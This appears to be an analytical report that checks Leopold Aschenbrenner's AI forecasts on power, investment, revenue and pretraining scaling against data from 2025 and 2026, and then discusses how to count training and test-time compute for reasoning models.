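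By mid-2025, companies had contracted for enough new electricity supply to bring AI to between 2.3% and 2.9% of US demand, compared with the 3% Aschenbrenner's path implied. Much of that supply had not yet been built, so these shares reflect the companies' expected needs rather than their actual use.

Aschenbrenner called power probably the biggest constraint on supply and proposed natural gas as the answer. He estimated that about 1,200 new wells could fuel a 100 GW cluster and that efficient gas plants take about two years to build. Dubach reports that waiting times for large gas turbines have since reached six years. If that is right, Aschenbrenner identified the problem correctly but was too optimistic about how quickly gas could solve it. The delay would matter most for the 10 GW and 100 GW clusters he expected around 2028 and 2030.

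### Investment

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $720 to $740 billion on buildings and equipment (capital expenditure, or capex) in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $515 billion of that in the first nine months.

Some of the money pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald puts that at 84% of their capex for all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. If none of the 2024 spending was for AI and all the growth since then is, they will spend about $480 billion on AI in 2026. The true figure is probably higher, since Aschenbrenner estimated that AI had already added $50 to $100 billion to big tech capex in 2024.

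*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the plans of five technology giants at up to $828 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX, which runs the Colossus sites in Tennessee, also plans to spend $88 billion in 2026, though this may include spending on its other businesses. World AI investment therefore very probably passed $500 billion, and Aschenbrenner's forecast was, if anything, too low.

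His next checkpoint is $1 trillion a year in AI spending by 2027. Finance.ua reports that the four largest spenders planned another $232 billion for the last quarter of 2026. At that pace, they would spend $928 billion in 2027, and SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion. Together the five companies would spend about $1.2 trillion, which would meet the checkpoint if at least 83% of it went to AI, even without counting other companies.

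The risk is that investors won't pay for it. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) calculated that five companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its own cash. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

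### Revenue

Aschenbrenner based his revenue forecast on OpenAI, whose annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reportedly doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Assuming it would keep doubling every six months, he projected $10 billion by early 2025. He then forecast that "a big tech company", such as Google or Microsoft, would reach $100 billion from AI products in mid-2026.

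The extrapolation itself gives a slightly later date. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so starting from $10 billion at the beginning of 2025 gives September 2026. Starting from $2 billion in February 2024 gives December 2026.

No big technology company seems to have reached $100 billion a year in AI revenue. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) gives quarterly revenue of $33.2 billion for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, up 48% in a year, but no separate figure for AI. If AI accounted for all of that growth, it added about $43 billion a year in revenue. The same calculation gives about $62 billion for Google Cloud, whose quarterly revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). To reach $100 billion, Google would also have needed $38 billion a year of AI revenue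 before that growth began, when its whole cloud business brought in about $60 billion a year.

To illustrate how Microsoft could do it, Aschenbrenner suggested that a third of the 350 million people who pay for Office might each pay $100 a month for an AI add-on. That would bring in $140 billion a year, more than all of Azure. Xinhua reports that revenue from the business version of Microsoft 365, which includes Office, grew only 17% over the year, so nothing close to that has happened.

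The companies that make leading models are easier to measure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI and about $17 billion for Anthropic, whose revenue had grown about 47% since the previous quarter. Annualizing each company's second- and third-quarter revenue and taking the midpoint gives run rates at the end of June of roughly $33 billion for OpenAI and $56 billion for Anthropic.

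| Who has to reach $100 billion | Run rate at mid-2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A big tech company, as Aschenbrenner wrote | not published | Very probably missed |
| OpenAI, whose trend he extended | about $33 billion | Missed by a factor of three |
| Any single AI developer | about $56 billion (Anthropic) | Missed by almost half |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | about $89 billion | Missed by a few months |
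| The whole industry | probably over $100 billion | Met |

The last row adds Microsoft's own AI sales, which had reached $13 billion a year in January 2025. These totals are approximate. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. Adding cloud companies to the total also counts some money twice, because AI developers spend much of their revenue on cloud computing.

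Aschenbrenner clearly meant one company, so the forecast failed. However, the whole industry reached his figure at about the right time, and the largest AI developer may be only about half a year late. In its filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026). At the third quarter's growth rate, it would pass $100 billion in December 2026, but Anthropic also warns in the filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026).

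OpenAI has fallen further behind. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue did not grow over two months. It rose from $2 billion to $50 billion in 33 months, doubling every 7.1 months on average. Doubling every six months would have brought it to about $90 billion.

Spending has exceeded Aschenbrenner's forecast, while revenue has fallen short of it. He expected investment to outpace revenue, but he also argued that each round of spending has to pay off to justify the next, and investors now worry about whether it will.

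### What is due in 2027

Aschenbrenner defines AGI as AI that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". He also writes that such systems will be able to do basically all cognitive jobs, which is a much harder test. The narrower definition is fairer to grade, because he argues that automating AI research is enough to start rapid further progress, and he allows that robotics and adoption in medicine and law may take longer.

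Aschenbrenner gives no probability, and his wording varies. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in one place, which a reader could take as 30%, and writes that "we are on course" for it in another, which sounds like 60% or more. If AGI does not arrive in time, the evidence will favour a sceptic who gave it 5% over Aschenbrenner by 95/70, or about 1.4 to 1, if his forecast is read as 30%, and by 95/40, or about 2.4 to 1, if it is read as 60%.

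The end of 2027 is the natural deadline, since he projects his trends up to then. Three results would each count as a miss:

- World AI investment for the year is below $1 trillion.
- No developer has used 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a training run, 100 times GPT-4. He thought a cluster two OOMs larger than GPT-4's "very likely" by then. Outsiders may be unable to check this one.
- AI companies still need people for research or engineering because their models cannot do the work.

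The last would count as a miss even if AI made every researcher several times faster. The industry was still some way from meeting that standard in September 2026. Anthropic reported that month that Claude led 26% of its research and development, and OpenAI's agents still needed help with many tasks lasting less than a day.

If the inputs grow as Aschenbrenner forecast but no model can do an AI researcher's job, he could say that developers did not unhobble their models enough. We can test that explanation against his list of what models lacked in 2024: long-term memory, knowledge of the user's company, and the ability to use a computer, think before answering, and work alone for days or weeks. If models have all of these by the end of 2027 and still cannot do the job, the explanation is wrong, and the most likely error is his assumption that five more orders of magnitude of effective compute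 would be enough.

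## Testing whether larger pretraining runs brought the predicted gains

Aschenbrenner's assumption that five more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute would be enough comes from OpenAI's GPT series. Each generation used roughly 100 times the training compute of the last and could clearly do more. In early 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Meta announced models pretrained with more compute than GPT-4, so forecasters could start to check whether the pattern continued.

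### One GPT number, two orders of magnitude

The *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness* compares each model with a student. The table uses that chapter's compute figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The last row extends the pattern by one step.

| Model | Training compute | Increase | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | | Preschooler | Writes a few plausible sentences, barely counts to five |
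| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 75x | Elementary-school pupil | Does very basic arithmetic, writes simple marketing copy |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 70x | Smart high-school student | Outscores most high-school students on the SAT |
| Next generation | about 2 × 10²⁷ | 100x | PhD or expert | |

The pattern rests on only two steps, and Aschenbrenner calls comparisons with human intelligence "difficult and flawed". He also picked the school years after seeing what the models could do.

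Model generations differed in their algorithms as well as in raw compute. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at its release as GPT-3 had at its own. From this, Aschenbrenner made a deliberately crude estimate that better algorithms supplied about half of the increase in effective compute between the two models. If so, effective compute rose by about 3.7 orders of magnitude, half of it from the 70-fold larger training run. A forecaster who expects the same jump from a 100-fold larger run with unchanged algorithms is therefore overestimating the gain.

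### What a tenfold run does to the loss

Scaling laws give a more exact prediction, but only of loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). They also found that loss falls 5% with each doubling of parameters. This gives nearly the same answer, since a run with ten times the compute can train a model about two and a half doublings larger.

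Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted a different curve, with a floor for the part of text that nobody could predict:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With GPT-4's compute and 20 tokens per parameter, N is about 4.2 × 10¹¹ and D is about 8.4 × 10¹². The two fractions add up to 0.144, for a total loss of 1.834. Ten times the compute lowers the total loss to 1.792.

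| Run compared with GPT-4 | Fall in total loss, Kaplan | Fall in total loss, Hoffmann | Fall in loss above the floor, Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 11% | 2.3% | 29% |
| 100x | 21% | 3.9% | 50% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because both curves extend far beyond the runs that researchers fitted them to and GPT-4's real design is not public. Even so, a reader told that a tenfold larger run cuts the loss by "2%", "11%" or "29%" could imagine three very different models.

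A small average gain can also add up over a long text. The fall in loss from 1.834 to 1.792 is 0.042 per token, or 42 over 1,000 tokens. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so the larger model typically gives a text of that length e⁴² (about 10¹⁸) times the probability that the smaller model gives it. These figures don't measure what the model can do for a user.

How much improvement users notice depends on the task. If a larger model gets each step right 99% of the time instead of 98%, users will hardly see a difference on one-step questions, but the success rate on a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row rises from 13% to 37%. Scaling laws do not predict these per-step rates, and developers change the models further in post-training before release.

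Progress on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, shows how badly people can misjudge the gains from larger training runs. When researchers released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. Its creators thought it would be impractical to do much better just by increasing budgets and model sizes, although scaling laws had been public for more than a year. According to Situational Awareness, the best score reached 50% by the middle of 2022, above the top of professional forecasters' range, and later passed 90%.

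### Reports that scaling had stalled

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how headlines in autumn 2024 declared scaling dead, because companies were reportedly no longer getting enough from larger pretraining runs to justify them. One of those runs produced Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally planned to release Orion as GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board improvement expected of GPT-5.

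In November 2024 Altman replied that "there is no wall", but he gave outsiders nothing they could check. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, later argued that pretraining still works but that training models to reason was temporarily a better use of compute. He expected developers to return to larger pretraining runs once reasoning, like pretraining, needed ten times the compute for each equal step of improvement.

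Another former OpenAI researcher, Rohan Pandey, argued that companies had not yet built the computers for a fair test. Estimates of OpenAI's hardware support him. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100, so a run 100 times larger than GPT-4's would take about 800,000 H100s for months. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and needed many of them to run ChatGPT and do experiments.

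The analysis by You also covers how often developers can scale up by a full generation. Releasing a model 100 times larger every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. Doing so every three years requires about fivefold annual growth, which he thought might be feasible. On the three-year schedule, the next generation after GPT-4 would be due in March 2026, so the absence of a GPT-4-sized jump in raw compute by early 2025 was no surprise.

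### GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Behemoth

Scores on GPQA, a set of very hard biology, chemistry and physics questions, allow a rough comparison of the three runs. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% and people with PhDs in the relevant field about 80%, and he expected models to master the test within a generation or two. The GPQA scores below are the developers' own figures.

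| Model | Estimated compute | Compared with GPT-4 | What the developer said | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ from test scores, about 2 × 10²⁶ from hardware | 3x or about 10x | Each OOM of compute brings new abilities, but this model would not top benchmarks | 71.4% |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22x | It used ten times the compute of earlier leading models | 75.4% |
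| Llama 4 Behemoth (previewed April 2025) | 5.2 × 10²⁵, preliminary | 2.5x | It beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests | 73.7% |

Epoch AI appears to have inferred the lower figure for GPT-4.5 from the model's test scores, so that figure can't be used to check whether extra compute brought the expected scores. The hardware provides a separate estimate. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30% of peak speed, the middle of those ranges gives 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the extremes give 9 × 10²⁵ and 4.3 × 10²⁶. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* also guessed at a tenfold increase, based on OpenAI's remark about orders of magnitude.

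GPT-4.5 scored like a model trained on 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the estimate from its hardware is about three times that, so it fell about half an order of magnitude short of Epoch AI's compute-to-score curves. This evidence is weak because inferring compute from scores is imprecise, and most of the gap disappears at the low end of the hardware range. It is still consistent with the former employees' account.

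However, GPT-4.5 was clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o. In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-4o scored 53.6% on GPQA and GPT-4.5 scored almost 18 points higher. On the 2024 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%. Neither model had been trained to reason at length. In pre-release testing, METR measured a 50% time horizon of around 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, between those of GPT-4o and o1.

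Smaller models had improved faster, which was a problem for OpenAI. Its own o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 79.7% on GPQA and 87.3% on the same AIME questions. OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, You told Transformer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Amodei, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million. GPT-4.5's size also made it expensive for customers, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens.

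Grok 3 and Behemoth are harder to interpret. Elon Musk called Grok 3 an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2, but nobody can grade that claim because capability has no agreed unit. According to Epoch AI's figures, Grok 3 used about 15 times as much compute as Grok 2.

Behemoth's compute figure comes from multiplying six operations by the 288 billion parameters the model uses for each token and by 30 trillion tokens. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that the model used more than three times GPT-4's compute. On either estimate, Grok 3 used at least seven times as much compute as Behemoth but scored only 1.7 points higher on GPQA.

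That would be a poor return if the two models differed only in compute, but Meta and xAI also used different training text and methods, and Meta was still training Behemoth when it published the score. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI partly tried to "brute force" its way to results with its later Grok 4, because money can buy compute more easily than better algorithms. The same may have been true of Grok 3.

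### Rival explanations

One explanation is that ability stopped rising with compute as predicted. Loss may keep falling while each further tenfold increase in compute adds less useful ability. OpenAI's disappointment with Orion and GPT-4.5's shortfall against Epoch AI's curves both fit this explanation. If it is right, a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's will also disappoint, and developers will keep pretraining runs about the same size and use new compute elsewhere.

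A second explanation is that the runs were too small to test the mapping. A full generation is two OOMs, but Behemoth was only about 0.4 OOM above GPT-4, GPT-4.5 about one and Grok 3 about 1.3. This explains why nobody got a GPT-5-sized jump, but a forecaster who accepts the mapping should still expect half a jump from half a generation. tmychow's *Pre-training isn’t dead, it’s just resting* also allowed for better algorithms, assuming that they cut the compute needed fourfold each year. At that rate, GPT-4.5's tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4, which came out two years earlier, amounts to about 2.2 OOMs of effective compute. At 3.0x a year, it amounts to 1.9 OOMs.

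GPT-4 was 3.7 OOMs above GPT-3, and by that measure GPT-4.5 should have brought between half and three fifths of the same improvement. The name GPT-4.5 was therefore about right, and the plan to call it GPT-5 was too ambitious even by the mapping's standard. Whether GPT-4.5 delivered the half step depends on the comparison. Many users compared it with GPT-4o, which already included over a year of improvements to GPT-4, so they saw only part of the gain. If the runs were simply too small, a run 100 times larger with current algorithms should produce a jump that is obvious without benchmarks.

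The third explanation is that larger pretraining runs did improve models, but newer methods achieved the same improvement for less money. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the reasoning techniques that researchers developed around September 2024, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same overall performance. A company would then have little reason to choose the larger pretraining run, even if more pretraining would still improve the model.

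Critics can ask why OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training and get both gains. If the model was too slow and expensive for that, then scaling up has a real limit. Epoch AI replies that post-training a model that large takes more time and compute for experiments, and that competitors left OpenAI no time. On this account, the limit came partly from the hardware and market of 2025. This is plausible, but the most direct test is missing because OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5.

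The cheaper-methods explanation implies that larger pretraining runs could become attractive again once post-training takes up most of the budget, because tripling post-training would then cost nearly as much as tripling the whole budget. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that developers were increasing post-training compute too quickly to sustain the pace for much more than a year. It therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

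More than one of these explanations can be true. The 2025 evidence best fits a mixture of the last two, because GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o without any reasoning training, and models that cost far less then outperformed it. That evidence can't rule out that returns to pretraining had also started to shrink.

### Whether the 2026 models rest on larger runs

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) gave a best guess, with "extremely wide uncertainty", that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. This seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3, unless GPT-4.5 was near the top of its hardware range or the report did not count xAI as a leading company.

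Two models that became public later look like better candidates. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and wrote in its system card that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against general release. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, attributed the jump largely to bigger or better pretraining. He speculated that the run took about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 48 times as much as GPT-4. According to leaked information, Mythos belongs to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus line.

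Greenblatt's figure has an advantage over estimates from test scores because he based it on how much compute Anthropic had, not on how strong the model was. However, it shows what Anthropic could have done, not what it did, and "bigger or better" covers two different causes. Gains from a more efficient pretraining method at the old scale would not be evidence for the predicted mapping from raw compute to capability. If Greenblatt is right about the size, You's 2025 estimate that nobody would do a new 10²⁷ pretraining run until 2027 was too cautious.

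OpenAI has released more detail about GPT-6 Astra, though not its training compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). The article describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, which can't be right. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kW, so 100,000 racks would need 14 GW before cooling.

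Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training took 90 to 120 days at the Abilene site in Texas, and estimates the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. Chips of that generation have a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 30% of peak, the calculation is:

100,000 × 0.3 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 90 to 120 days ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Astra's estimated compute is 28 to 37 times GPT-4's and three to four times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. It is 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude below Aschenbrenner's trend line of half an order of magnitude a year, a gap within the estimate's error. Epoch AI's prediction that the next flagship would use more compute than GPT-4.5 looks right, since even the low estimate for Astra is above the top of GPT-4.5's range.

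The share of this compute that went to pretraining is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and Brockman said that a lot of the compute went into safety and alignment. If half went to pretraining, Astra's pretraining run would have used only one and a half to two times as much compute as GPT-4.5's, and less than Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 3's training.

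Astra's results would not settle the argument even with a known split, because the improvement over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varies so much between tests. These are OpenAI's own figures:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1, software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
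| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The first row of the table supports the view that larger pretraining runs bring gains, while the last row gives reason to doubt it. GPQA separated the models of 2025 well, but top scores are now close to its maximum. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Fable 5.1 still leads on software engineering, by 167 to 164. On the index, Astra looks like a normal step for a new leading model, far smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

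The 2026 models are some evidence against the claim that pretraining stopped producing gains. OpenAI would be unlikely to list pretraining first among its bets if its own experiments showed no gains, and Mythos was a large jump that an informed outsider attributed mainly to pretraining. The models are less helpful for deciding whether earlier runs were too small or other methods were temporarily cheaper, because both explanations predict gains when pretraining grows again.

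The next run should be a more useful test. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI to use 400,000 GPUs for its next model, though he gave no date. If they ran for as long as Astra's training run, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 110 to 150 times GPT-4's total. That would be the first run a full generation above GPT-4 in raw compute, and it would come at least three and a half years after GPT-4.

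If returns to pretraining have collapsed, the new base model, before any post-training, should be barely better than Astra's. If the earlier runs were too small, it should be much better, including at tasks OpenAI never trained it for. If methods that need less compute have overtaken pretraining, the base model should still improve steadily, and its lead over a smaller model should hold or grow when both get the same reasoning training. Outsiders could tell these outcomes apart only if OpenAI published the base model's scores and the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and it has published neither for Astra.

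A lack of hardware will soon stop being a reason to delay the test. In December 2025, Lee expected that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would take about two weeks. If a company has such a site and still doesn't do the run, it probably expects a better return from using the chips for something else.

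## Counting compute when models reason at length

A compute threshold is easy to check when nearly all of a model's compute goes into pretraining. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI, so the pretraining compute was nearly the total. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning and from the compute they use while answering. A model can therefore reach the level of ability that a forecaster tied to 10²⁶ FLOP with less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.

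### GPT-5 and Grok 4

xAI and OpenAI released their flagship models within a month of each other in the summer of 2025. In the data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the estimate for GPT-5 is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. That is three times GPT-4's compute and about 35 times less than another hundredfold step would have needed. Grok 4 used about eight times as much as GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

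| | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All training | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Pretraining | 3 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| ECI score | 150.0 | 147.4 |

The split between pretraining and reinforcement learning compute is very uncertain for both Grok 4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used 10% as much compute as pretraining for o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. A slide at xAI's Grok 4 launch implied 100% for that model. Epoch AI used these percentages as the low and high cases for Grok 4, assumed that xAI had pretrained it with as much compute as Grok 3, and took the geometric mean of the two cases. The GPT-5 rows apply the same percentages to its estimated total compute.

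Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's total by multiplying Grok 3's by about 1.4. This gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if Grok 3 used about 3.6 × 10²⁶, the value behind the Grok 4 rows above, but 6.5 × 10²⁶ if Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶, Epoch AI's separate estimate. The two results for Grok 4 are inconsistent, but they differ by only about a tenth of an OOM.

"Equal compute" can mean equal chip time or equal FLOP. Chips do less useful arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. If xAI's slide compared chip time, the midpoints of those ranges imply that reinforcement learning used half as many FLOP as pretraining.

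Compute estimates also depend on the number format, because chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Those hours amount to 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% of the chip's 8-bit peak, or half as much at 30% of its 16-bit peak. This is why the 16-bit conversion used earlier for GPT-4 gives a cost of over $900 million for a run of Grok 4's size.

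Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had no time in 2025 to give a model as large as GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. To match GPT-4.5's compute by giving a smaller model more reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have needed high-quality practice problems that it probably did not have. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

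Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company was not saving compute overall. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI learned from experiments how to train GPT-5 with less compute, but forecasts stated in training FLOP normally leave experiments out.

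### Three ways to count

A grader could reasonably use any of these counting rules:

- The pretraining count includes only the compute for learning to predict text and other data. It is the quantity that scaling laws describe.
- The weights count includes all the compute that shaped the model's parameters, which researchers also call weights. It adds reinforcement learning and, on some readings, the production of synthetic training data.
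- The converted count starts from pretraining and adds a credit for test-time compute, using an exchange rate between the two.

Synthetic data makes it unclear which compute to count toward a model's weights. Epoch AI asks whether, when a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the large model's own training belongs in the small model's total. Suppose the large model is the size of GPT-4.5, has a trillion active parameters, and writes a trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, the writing takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a few percent of GPT-5's total. Training the large model takes about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, several times GPT-5's total. Counting only the writing is more sensible if the large model also serves customers, but if the developer trained it solely to teach the small model, leaving out its training compute is hard to justify.

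*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* separates compute used to answer customers from compute used to produce answers that later become training data. A developer can run the same model on the same problem for either purpose, but only the second use should count toward the compute used to make a model's weights.

Converting inference compute into equivalent training compute requires an exchange rate. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated several in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, more than a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. They studied five techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and repeated sampling, in which a model writes many answers and keeps the best.

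| Kind of task | Extra test-time compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on particular facts or narrow skills | 1 to 2 OOMs | about 1 OOM |
| Tasks that involve a sequence of reasoning steps or split into easier parts | 2 to 3 OOMs | about 2 OOMs |
| Tasks whose answers a computer can check cheaply, such as coding problems and formal proofs | 5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 4 OOMs |

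The rate at which search can replace training also changes with skill. Villalobos and Atkinson tested game-playing programs of different sizes on the board game Hex and varied how many positions each one searched before moving. Among weak players, 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra search replaced about one OOM of training. Among strong players, 1.1 OOMs of extra search replaced 1.6 OOMs of training. Near perfect play, neither could replace the other.

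The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, later found a similar rate for language models. In its paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model needs 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 1.6 million. MIRI gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is only about 1.2. Both values fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave.

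Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, condensed such results into a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective OOMs = OOMs of pretraining + 0.7 × OOMs of test-time compute

Ord warned against relying on it too heavily, because longer reasoning helps much more on some tasks than on others. He also noted that many techniques stop improving answers after a certain amount of extra compute.

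### One forecast, three verdicts

One example is the claim that no model trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP will score 150 on the ECI. GPT-5 was the first model to reach that score.

| Count | GPT-5's compute | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Very probably wrong |
| Weights | 6 × 10²⁵, or 2.6 × 10²⁶ if it includes training a teacher the size of GPT-4.5 | Probably wrong, but right with such a teacher |
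| Converted | 3 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ | Very probably right |

The verdict on the weights count is only "probably" because Epoch AI's compute estimate is so uncertain. If its range is a 90% interval and the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in four chance that GPT-5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5 learned from a teacher model trained with that much compute.

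The converted figure assumes that GPT-5 uses 30 times as many tokens when it reasons at length as when it answers directly. That multiple comes from an early reasoning model, and GPT-5's could be quite different. By Ord's rule, 30 times the tokens is equivalent to 11 times the pretraining compute. The verdict doesn't depend much on the multiple, since anything above about six puts GPT-5 past 10²⁶, even from the low end of its pretraining range. It also doesn't depend much on the rate at which test-time compute replaces training compute. If an order of magnitude more test-time compute is equivalent to only half an order of magnitude more training compute, GPT-5 still comes out at 1.6 × 10²⁶ or more.

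The forecaster might instead have claimed that 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for a score of 150. Grok 4 used more than that under every counting rule and scored 147.4. GPT-4.5 probably did too and scored 137.2. That claim fails however the grader counts compute, at least for these two developers. The counting rule matters most for claims that a certain amount of compute is necessary, because a developer can reach the predicted score with compute that the forecaster never counted.

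### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

Ord has argued that the uncounted compute accounts for most of the progress. A reasoning model can beat the model it came from by giving better answers at the same length and by making good use of much longer ones. On MATH level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* puts the first effect at 6 percentage points and the second at 28. So 82% of the gain came from reasoning up to 30 times as long, and whoever runs the model pays for that reasoning on every question.

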